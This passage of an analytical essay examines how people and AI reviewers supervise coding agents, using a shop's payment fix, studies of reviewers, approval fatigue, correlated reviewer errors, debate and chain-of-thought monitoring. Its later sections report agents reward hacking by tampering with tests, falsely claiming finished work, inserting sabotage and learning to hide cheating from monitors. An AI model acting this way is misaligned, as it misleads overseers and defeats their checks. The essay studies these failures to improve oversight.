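The reasons behind the code are harder to recover, because an agent can read the code but may have no record of why somebody wrote it that way. An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that some of this knowledge passes by word of mouth, and that a developer can ask a colleague about it but a model can't. In the survey, 83.5% rated it effective to have agents pause and ask a person when they lack such knowledge, though this works only while someone remembers the answer. A practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that AI may otherwise invent a convincing reason.

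Reasons are much easier to record when the decision is made. When the agent makes the decision, this could take very little effort, since it can add a sentence about the card processor's retries as it writes the code.

Another interviewee proposed what Lyu and colleagues call "regenerative software". A team would keep the specifications, tests and constraints, and have agents rebuild the code whenever it needed to change. Nobody would maintain the old code, so technical debt would matter much less. But missing reasons would matter more, because code often contains rules that nobody wrote down anywhere else, and a rebuild can lose them. If the specification leaves out wholesale customers, each new version may block their repeat orders again.

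Teams that leave maintenance to agents also depend on the companies that supply those agents. Interviewees reported that an update to the underlying model could change how their agents behaved, even when the team had changed nothing. A team that understands its code can at least take over maintenance if the new model does worse.

### When people still need to understand the code

Whether to put off understanding a change depends on how often and how urgently someone will need that understanding. For most code, waiting is the better choice. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs an hour to understand each change properly. One change in 50 later causes a problem, and someone starting from nothing then needs ten hours to understand it, even with an agent's help. Understanding all 50 changes in advance costs $5,000, while waiting costs $1,000.

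Now suppose the problem stops the shop from taking payments, which costs $2,000 an hour. An engineer who already understands the change can fix the problem in one hour, so the outage costs $2,000. An engineer starting from nothing needs ten hours, so the outage costs $20,000. Understanding the change beforehand costs about $7,000 in total, including the initial $5,000, compared with $21,000 for waiting. The shop should therefore make sure somebody understands its payment code, but it can leave the page layout to agents.

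The need for that knowledge is clearest during an outage. A practitioner cited by Tavantzis and colleagues says that a ten-minute fix can turn into a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Those times are illustrative, but the fault-finding experiment also found that people were slower in unfamiliar code. After adjusting for differences such as programming skill, Oertel and colleagues estimated that participants needed 87 seconds to find each fault in unfamiliar code and 33 seconds in code they had written. A good agent might find the fault faster than that, but someone would still have to decide whether to stop taking payments, restore the previous version or let some double charges through, and would need to know how each choice would affect customers.

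Security flaws vary in how much understanding it takes to find them. Tests usually cover the intended uses of a system, so they can miss the unintended ones that attackers look for. In a Microsoft project that Liu and colleagues examined, GitHub Copilot wrote code that inserted a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query. This could have let an attacker run their own commands on the database, and it stayed in the code for several weeks. An automated scan can detect that pattern without anyone understanding the system. It is less likely to detect that a discount code meant for staff also works for customers, because that requires knowing who is supposed to get the discount.

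Human understanding matters most when the purpose of the software changes. Suppose the shop starts selling subscriptions and lets customers buy several at once as gifts. Two identical charges within a minute may now be what the customer wants. The duplicate check still works as written, and it passes all its regression tests because they only check that the system behaves as it did before. An agent can rewrite the check in minutes, but someone has to realise that the old rule no longer fits the business and decide what should replace it.

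None of this requires the manager to know all 600 lines. Storey notes that no single person has to understand a whole system, and that a team may not need to understand the details of the implementation. What the team needs to understand about the payment fix might fit on a page that states what counts as a duplicate, why the limit is 60 seconds, which customers are exempt and how to switch the check off. Someone at the shop should be able to explain that page without asking the agent.

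## How well do people supervise AI agents?

Someone who understands a payment system can still approve a faulty fix to it. Company records show whether a person reviewed a change, but not whether that person would have noticed a fault in it. Reviewers' ability to notice faults matters because many agent systems depend on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The best evidence about this ability comes from small experiments in which the researchers knew where the faults were.

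### Checking an agent's answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, browses the web and runs code. It shows a log of its steps with summaries and screenshots, then gives an answer.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over its browser. The agent still failed at one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right total. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items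 in the basket when there were only two.

Participants found the logs long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written justification with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written justification and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A process can look reasonable even when the agent has made up a fact, such as a ticket price, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

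For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
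| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but not more often. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly because people had rejected two correct answers with the original display. With the new display, those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right, perhaps because they saw a column of green ticks.

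With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Participants could use a browser to redo the agent's work, but several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. People may therefore catch fewer errors outside the laboratory.

### Faults that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a silent fault, such as mishandling an unusual case. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

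Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the fault, so a manager would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they were.

The time they took was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They spent 62% of the time not typing when they resolved the fault and 43% when they didn't, presumably because they were reading and thinking. A firm that measured supervision by clicks and keystrokes might therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

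More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with failing tests, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

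### How developers decide they have checked enough

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they put in much of their effort before the agent started. Some kept lists of things the agent must never delete, while others relied on the default settings. The developers split jobs into pieces small enough to test separately, and one wrote the crucial lines himself when the agent's plan kept missing the point.

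Once the agent was running, the developers rarely watched it. Most of their tasks were small and finished quickly, so watching had little benefit. They suspected trouble when a run took unusually long or a conversation went through many turns. One developer found that a new instruction didn't correct an agent that had gone wrong, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Checking the finished work took more effort. Each time an agent corrected something, developers felt they had to review the whole change again in case it had altered something else. To keep this manageable, they used four shortcuts:

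- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

These shortcuts can be sensible. One developer let an agent "run wild" on prototypes, where a fault would do little harm, while another read every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. But silent faults pass tests by definition, and in the aquarium calculation a reasonable plan produced a wrong answer.

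The riskiest shortcut is trusting the agent on unfamiliar work, because developers then check less where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more if they agreed, but agreement is weaker evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

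### What approvals and interruptions reveal

Usage data cover far more people than interviews do, but they record users' clicks without showing what users noticed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action, such as running a command, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

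An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% of commands if that many were safe and useful. People may reject plans more often because they pay more attention to them, but plans also give them more to disagree with. Users' settings are clearer evidence that they wanted fewer requests. Of all users, 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

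Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when it matters, so they aren't necessarily giving up oversight. There is a good case for this, since someone who doesn't have to approve every harmless command has more attention left for noticing that the agent has misunderstood the job. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is hard to do without following the work. Another 17% of interruptions happened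 because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

But some of the rise in the interruption rate is to be expected when users turn approvals off, since a user who approves each command can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. The increase is also small compared with the growth in autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those contained a mistake the user would have wanted to stop.

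Anthropic's data therefore show that a falling approval count is a poor measure of declining supervision, but they don't show that experienced users step in at the right moments. To test that, researchers would have to plant mistakes in agents' work and compare how often new and experienced users stop them. The closest test so far is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which frequent users of agents were no better at finding silent faults. But participants in that experiment checked short pieces of code, and experience may help more with noticing when an agent goes wrong during a long task.

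People also seem to be less involved where supervision is harder. For agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Its own coding agent partly makes up for the reduced involvement by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

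### Four reasons people miss mistakes

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that the agent had inserted. Some of them may not have looked. But when a monitoring system explicitly warned developers, 56% still accepted the malicious code. This is better evidence of bias, because these developers had been given a reason to doubt the code.

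**Approval fatigue** sets in when people have answered so many requests that they stop reading them. In an experiment Anthropic reports, 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent, and in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes attention as a limited budget, so asking people to approve hundreds of harmless actions leaves them less attention for a dangerous one.

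Fatigue explains only part of the result, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They were working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own code may well do better. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check.

**Loss of situational awareness** means that a supervisor no longer knows what the agent has done, what state the work is in, or what will happen next. This can happen even to a well-rested, sceptical supervisor. Developers who ran several agents at once told Long and colleagues that they forgot what they had asked each one to do, or came back to find that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

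Much of the relevant research concerns older automation. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. As *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) summarises her point, automation leaves people to monitor a system that usually works and to intervene when it fails in unfamiliar ways, and people are poorly suited to both tasks. Later studies of such automation found that people monitored reliable systems less, and that high levels of automation left them less able to understand the situation and take over. The comparison with coding agents is imperfect because an operator of older machinery often oversaw the same process every day, while a coding agent may do a different job each hour. But the agent also leaves a written record that can help a supervisor catch up.

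**Loss of skill** takes longer, and the evidence for it is the weakest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. This doesn't show that they later became worse at judging essays. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. If developers do lose skill, they will probably miss more faults, since the advanced programmers did much better in the experiment. But showing that agents cause the loss would require following the same developers for months or years.

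The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A break may cure fatigue, but supervisors still won't know what the agent did while they were away. Neither a break nor a better log restores a skill they have stopped practising.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, and that these mechanisms reinforce one another. As agents take over the work, people follow it less closely and practise it less. They then approve actions they haven't properly understood. If developers train agents on those approvals as evidence of good work, they will reward whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next generation of agents is then harder to supervise, and people's attention declines further.

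The loop is plausible, but the individual steps are better supported than the whole. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and don't measure whether training on careless approvals has made any agent harder to check. Some evidence also suggests that supervisors can improve. In the experiment with silent faults, participants fixed 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers had shown them how well their first solutions had worked. Supervisors at work seldom get such prompt and reliable feedback on what they missed.

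Mitchell and colleagues also reply to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these will help, but warn that explanations can also increase misplaced trust, and the study of the new Magentic-UI display supports this warning. The third is that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. They respond that safety rules require human oversight now, and that training on people's preferences is unreliable if those people have stopped paying attention.

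Even a skilled and alert supervisor can have too much to check. One concern in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, is oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Oversight saturation occurs when agents produce more that needs human judgement than the available people can judge. It can happen on a supervisor's first morning, before fatigue or loss of skill sets in.

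Overloaded reviewers may be hard to spot from outside because they can keep approving actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that requiring equal review of every action can preserve the appearance of scrutiny while each action gets less of it. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal when the volume of work persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity, particularly if submitting more work is easy and someone other than the submitter is accountable for the errors.

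The reviewer may still take the blame. *Flow-by-Flow* borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for an automated system without having meaningful control over it. A manager who must approve hundreds of changes a day would be in that position.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, most of whom ran two to four coding agents at once, most commonly three. None had run more than eight in an ordinary setup, though one had given small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. The researchers then built a dashboard that planned the work, kept a log and flagged agents that needed attention. In a test with 16 developers, the dashboard let people supervise about one more agent at peak and complete tasks 63% faster. It did not significantly improve how much control they felt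 they had or how well they felt they could redirect an agent.

Nobody can read everything even one agent writes as it works. According to figures Long and colleagues cite, coding agents produce text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. The number of agents a person can supervise therefore depends on how much of their work the person has to check.

Suppose each agent returns one change an hour. A quick check takes 3 minutes and catches 40% of faults, while a careful check takes 15 minutes and catches 80%. Each fault the supervisor catches takes another 20 minutes to sort out, including a second look at the corrected change. Then

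agents per person = 60 / (minutes per check + share of changes with a caught fault × 20)

If 10% of changes are faulty, a careful supervisor catches a fault in 8% of all changes and can manage 60 / (15 + 0.08 × 20) ≈ 3.6 agents.

Which check is better depends on what a missed fault costs. The careful check takes 12 minutes longer per change, which costs $20 if the supervisor's time costs $100 an hour. Over 100 changes, it costs an extra $2,000 and catches four more faults, or $500 per additional fault. Sorting out each of those faults costs another $33, so the careful check saves money if a missed fault costs more than about $530.

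| Share of changes that are faulty | Agents per person, quick check | Agents per person, careful check | Careful check pays if a missed fault costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.0 | 3.9 | $2,530 |
| 10% | 15.8 | 3.6 | $530 |
| 30% | 11.1 | 3.0 | $200 |

If 10% of changes are faulty, one developer at the online shop could supervise 15 agents that adjust page layouts, where a missed fault might cost $50, but only three that work on payments, where it might cost thousands. Improving the agents barely raises the number that a careful supervisor can manage, because the supervisor spends most of the time checking changes that turn out to be fine. Better agents mainly make quick checks sensible for more kinds of work. The remaining faults are then rarer, so the supervisor gets less practice at finding them.

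Cheap agents also make careful checking look more expensive. If the supervisor could spend the same hour directing other agents in work worth $400, every figure in the last column would quadruple. A firm that counts the extra output but not the cost of missed faults will therefore assign each person too many agents to supervise.

The example rests on two assumptions that favor supervisors. The first is that they are busy every minute, which would leave agents whose changes arrive together waiting a long time, as in the code review queue. The second is that the fiftieth check is as good as the first. Someone with 15 agents would reach the fiftieth check in a little over three hours, while someone with three would need more than two working days. Nobody has shown that attention to whole changes fades as quickly as it did for the single commands in Anthropic's experiment, but if it does, the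 quick checks will catch fewer faults than assumed in the table.

How much checking an agent needs depends on more than its error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second system's errors were easier to predict. If each review took equally long, one person could cover about a third more of the second system's work.

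## Can AI systems check the work of AI agents?

If a careful person can supervise only three or four coding agents, the online shop could have other AI systems do most of the checking. AI checkers can increase in number as fast as the agents, and checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works with a single multiplication.

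The payment fix is only partly like this. If an agent reports that it has found the cause of the double charges, a checker can reproduce the fault and see whether the fix removes it. But the manager also wants to know that the 600 lines break nothing else. No single calculation can show that, and confirming that no faults remain is much harder than confirming one that somebody has found.

How well AI systems can check an agent's work depends largely on the kind of checker. Tests and formal proofs check code against a specification, a written statement of what the code should do. An AI reviewer reads a code change and judges it, as a colleague would.

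### Checking against a specification

A test runs the code on particular cases, whereas a formal proof is a mathematical argument that the code meets its specification in every case. A computer can verify the proof line by line. Suppose the specification forbids charging a customer the same amount twice within 60 seconds. A test might submit two identical payments 20 seconds apart and confirm that only one goes through. A proof would cover every amount, every gap and every order of events, including rare combinations that no one would think to test.

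Neither can reveal that the specification is wrong. This specification requires the code to block wholesale customers' repeat orders, so a valid proof would guarantee that the shop turns those customers away every time. An AI reviewer with access to past orders might notice the problem, but it might also miss it, or notice it on one run and not the next.

| Fault in the payment fix | Tests | Formal proof | AI reviewer |
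|---|---|---|---|
| An old double charge can happen again | Catch it if one replays that charge | Catches it | Will probably catch it |
| Two servers charge the same card at the same instant | Usually miss it | Catches it if the proof covers both servers | May catch it |
| Wholesale customers can't repeat an order | Miss it unless somebody wrote a test for it | Misses it if the specification omits the exception | May catch it if it can see past orders |
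| The agent weakened a test that the code was failing | Miss it, because the weakened test passes | Is unaffected if the agent can't edit the specification | Can see it in the diff |

Tests are especially good at catching work that an agent wrongly considers finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. A passing result is useful only if the test ran properly, on the version of the code that will go live, and can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. A test system can run without faults and still fail to make that distinction.

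If an agent supplies both the code and a proof that it meets its specification, a computer can check the proof, and the manager can read the specification instead of the 600 lines of code. The specification may be much shorter, but somebody still has to notice that it doesn't cover wholesale customers.

### When two reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose the shop uses two AI reviewers, A and B, and each misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, B also misses 20% of what A missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if B misses 60% of what A missed, together they miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. For every 100 faults, that would look like this:

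| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| A misses | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The manager can't detect the overlap from either reviewer's own record, because each still catches 80 faults. A and B reach the same verdict on 84 of the 100 faults, compared with 68 if their mistakes were unrelated, and this extra agreement could even wrongly reassure the manager.

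A less accurate second reviewer can be more useful than a more accurate one if its mistakes overlap less with the first reviewer's. If one reviewer misses 20% of faults and a second misses 35%, but their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.35 = 7%. This is a reason to pair an AI reviewer with tests, which miss faults for different reasons, before adding another AI reviewer.

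Researchers have mostly measured shared errors with multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models choose the same wrong answer. On questions with three wrong options, two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more agreement than chance, reaching 97% for two closely related Llama models. In its largest dataset, which covered 349 models, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement.

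More accurate models also made more similar errors, so a second opinion may add less as models improve. This doesn't make them worse checkers overall, because two models that each miss 5% of faults miss at most 5% together, even if they always miss the same ones.

Asking many models to vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose it. Some of the shortfall may have occurred because weaker models outvoted the best one, but if the 15 models' errors had been unrelated, they would usually have corrected one another.

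Using models from different developers to check each other's work helps less than a manager might hope, because they can make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to give it with high confidence. The sample is small, and not every comparison with chance was statistically significant.

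*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If *n* judges vote and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, they are worth

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if the correlation between their errors is about 0.44. The errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and at that level even a thousand judges would be equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones.

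Shared errors matter most when a model checks its own work. An agent that took "prevent duplicate charges" to include wholesale orders will probably read the request the same way when it reviews the code, even in a fresh session with no memory of writing it. *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Yet nearly half the organisations in the survey Kerner reported rely on this kind of self-review.

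None of these studies reports the overlap for code review. A multiple-choice question offers only a few ways to be wrong, whereas a code reviewer usually fails by missing a problem. The 60% in the example is therefore an assumption that a firm would have to replace with its own measurements.

### What AI code reviewers catch

Automated review increased at the company that He and colleagues studied, but the increase doesn't show which faults the AI reviewers caught. Experiments with known faults are more informative. In Vaid's study of cheating, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 submissions that cheated. This result is impressive, but the task was narrow because every cheat exploited the same kind of faulty test and broke an explicit instruction. By contrast, blocking wholesale customers' orders breaks no instruction that the reviewer has seen.

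Testing an AI reviewer on a firm's own code requires a carefully chosen sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 1,000 pieces of work, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 have defects. A representative sample of 100 would contain only two defects, so a single miss would cut the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. Testing 40 of each kind gives a steadier estimate, but the firm must then adjust the results for how common each kind is.

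Skipping that adjustment can make a reviewer look far more useful than it is. Suppose a reviewer flags 32 of the 40 defective changes, 20 of the 40 borderline ones and 4 of the 40 routine ones. In the test, 32 of its 56 flags (57%) are on defective changes. Among 1,000 ordinary changes, the same reviewer would flag 16 defective, 15 borderline and 95 routine ones, so only 16 of its 126 flags (13%) would be on defective changes.

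Developers may stop reading flags if they find that seven in eight are false alarms. Even clear warnings often fail, as they did with 56% of the developers in the sabotage study that Long and colleagues cite. If the shop's developers heeded only 44% of warnings, a reviewer that caught 80% of faults would lead them to fix only about 35% of all faults.

The share of a reviewer's comments that developers act on is a weak measure of the reviewer's quality. A developer may rename a variable because that takes less time than arguing, and dismiss a correct comment about wholesale orders because it would take a day to investigate. The measure is even weaker when a coding agent responds to the comments, because the agent may do whatever the reviewer asks.

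Stricter instructions can make a reviewer catch more bad work but also reject more good work. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to separate sound research proposals from weak ones and compared their answers with experts' judgements. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised only 5.4% of the weak proposals and accepted every sound one. A stricter prompt raised the share of weak proposals it recognised to 55.6% but lowered the share of sound ones it accepted to 74.4%. A code reviewer's detection rate is also hard to interpret without its rate of false alarms.

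### Work with no agreed right answer

Research proposals are also a good test of how well AI systems can check work that nobody can run to see whether it succeeds. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It treated the proposal that experienced researchers preferred as the correct answer.

To produce that key, the researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterwards among the scores in which researchers had strong confidence. Some early disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs and estimated human agreement of 77%.

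The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 of 92, where guessing would average 46. A model that guessed would do this well about 4% of the time, and if 20 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one did this well. The 60% score is therefore weak evidence of research judgement. Fable 5's score of 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions is harder to attribute to luck.

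Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, a score can easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, so the results are weak evidence of which model judges proposals best.

Models that score near 50% are probably not showing better judgement than the experts, because guessing would produce the same scores. A model with better judgement could in principle score badly, because the answer key records which proposals researchers preferred, not which would have worked.

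Models do much better when they get feedback on whether they were right. *TasteVal* (2026) had models choose experiments and learn from the results, and the best model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. This isn't a controlled comparison, because choosing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, but it suggests that the shop should trust an AI reviewer more on whether the double charges have stopped than on whether the design will suit the business in two years.

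### Helping a weaker judge supervise a stronger system

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a weaker judge, a person or a less capable AI system, supervise a stronger AI system. In one such method, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 while at OpenAI.

For the payment fix, one system would argue for merging the code and the other against. The opponent might claim that the code rejects a second wholesale order placed within a minute of the first, and cite the line responsible and an order from last week that it would have blocked. The defender might reply that another line exempts wholesale accounts. The manager could then settle the dispute by reading those two lines and running that order through the code, without reading the other 598 lines.

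Debate works if a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an able opponent who is looking for its weakest point. It fails if the judge doesn't know enough to recognise the flaw, or if the more persuasive debater wins regardless of who is right. Shared errors are a problem here too. If both debaters are copies of one model and neither has heard of the wholesale customers, neither will mention them to the judge.

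A weaker system can also supervise a stronger one by reading its chain of thought, the text that many models write while working towards an answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor o3-mini, a more capable model, for reward hacking on coding tasks. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the job, for example by tampering with a test. GPT-4o was effective at detecting it, and monitoring the reasoning could work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If the reasoning includes a plan to change the test, the monitor doesn't have to work out from the code why the test changed.

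A model's written reasoning helps a monitor only as far as it reflects what the model then does. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their final output. Two AI monitors then read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. Across three benchmarks, the training raised the monitors' accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points, where guessing scores 50%. In one case accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, which still left the monitor wrong about three times in ten.

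### Penalising what a model writes

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for the "bad thoughts" a monitor finds in their reasoning does not stop most of the misbehaviour and makes the models hide their intent.

Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 20 of 100 jobs and mentions it in its reasoning in 18 of those 20. After the penalty, it still takes 20 shortcuts but mentions only 7. A supervisor relying on a monitor that reads the reasoning would see 61% fewer shortcuts, although the agent takes as many as before and the number the monitor misses has risen from 2 to 13.

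This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, and leaving a sentence out lowers it as much as doing the job properly. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's home-remodelling contractor neglects detail because his pay depends only on the part of the job that somebody measures.

Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to pass a set of visible programming tests without alerting a monitor that read its reasoning. In 86% of its attempts, the code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor caught about 1% of these cheats. The researchers picked this version of the model because it concealed its failures, so the figures are worse than would be typical.

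A small amount of this pressure may do little harm. OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models it went on to release, and concluded that the training was unlikely to have made them much harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, examined that evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and judged that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Some of the damage also seems reversible. When Anwar and colleagues applied their training to three models whose reasoning had become less informative, the training restored much of what a monitor could learn from that reasoning. The model that had concealed its failures then cheated in 27% of its attempts instead of 86%, and the monitor caught 37% of the cheats.

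A company that finds a bad plan in an agent's reasoning can reject the code or stop the agent. Using the discovery to train the agent's reasoning is dangerous, because the agent may learn to leave such plans out of its reasoning while still acting on them.

### Who checks the checker?

Using an AI reviewer moves the principal-agent problem to the reviewer, because the reviewer is also an agent working for the shop. The manager can't easily see whether it considered all 600 lines (hidden action) or whether it is poor at payment code (hidden information). If it approves code that the manager would have rejected, the shop bears a residual loss.

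Using an AI reviewer can still be worthwhile, because the reviewer is easier to test than a code change. If a manager plants 100 faults and counts how many the reviewer finds, the result gives some indication of how well it will check the next thousand pull requests, while reading one pull request only informs the manager about that one.

In the earlier payment example, an unreviewed change had an expected loss of $2,000, and a careful human review costing $300 cut that loss to $500. Suppose an AI review costs $10, including a share of the cost of testing the reviewer, and cuts the expected loss to $1,000.

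| Who reviews the change | Cost of review | Expected loss | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| AI reviewer | $10 | $1,000 | $1,010 |
| Person | $300 | $500 | $800 |
| Both, with unrelated errors | $310 | $250 | $560 |
| Both, if the person misses 40% of what the AI missed | $310 | $400 | $710 |

On these numbers, the AI reviewer halves the expected loss at almost no cost, but the shop does even better by also keeping the human reviewer. For a page layout with an expected loss of $100, the AI reviewer alone would be the best choice, because human review costs more than the expected loss it could prevent.

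The reviewer's test results can go out of date. A new version of the coding agent may make different mistakes from the ones the manager planted, and an updated reviewer may catch different mistakes. Training can also weaken a check. If developers reward an agent for work that an AI grader approves, the agent will get better at winning approval, but not always at doing the job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* illustrates how a score can keep rising after the quality it is supposed to measure has peaked.

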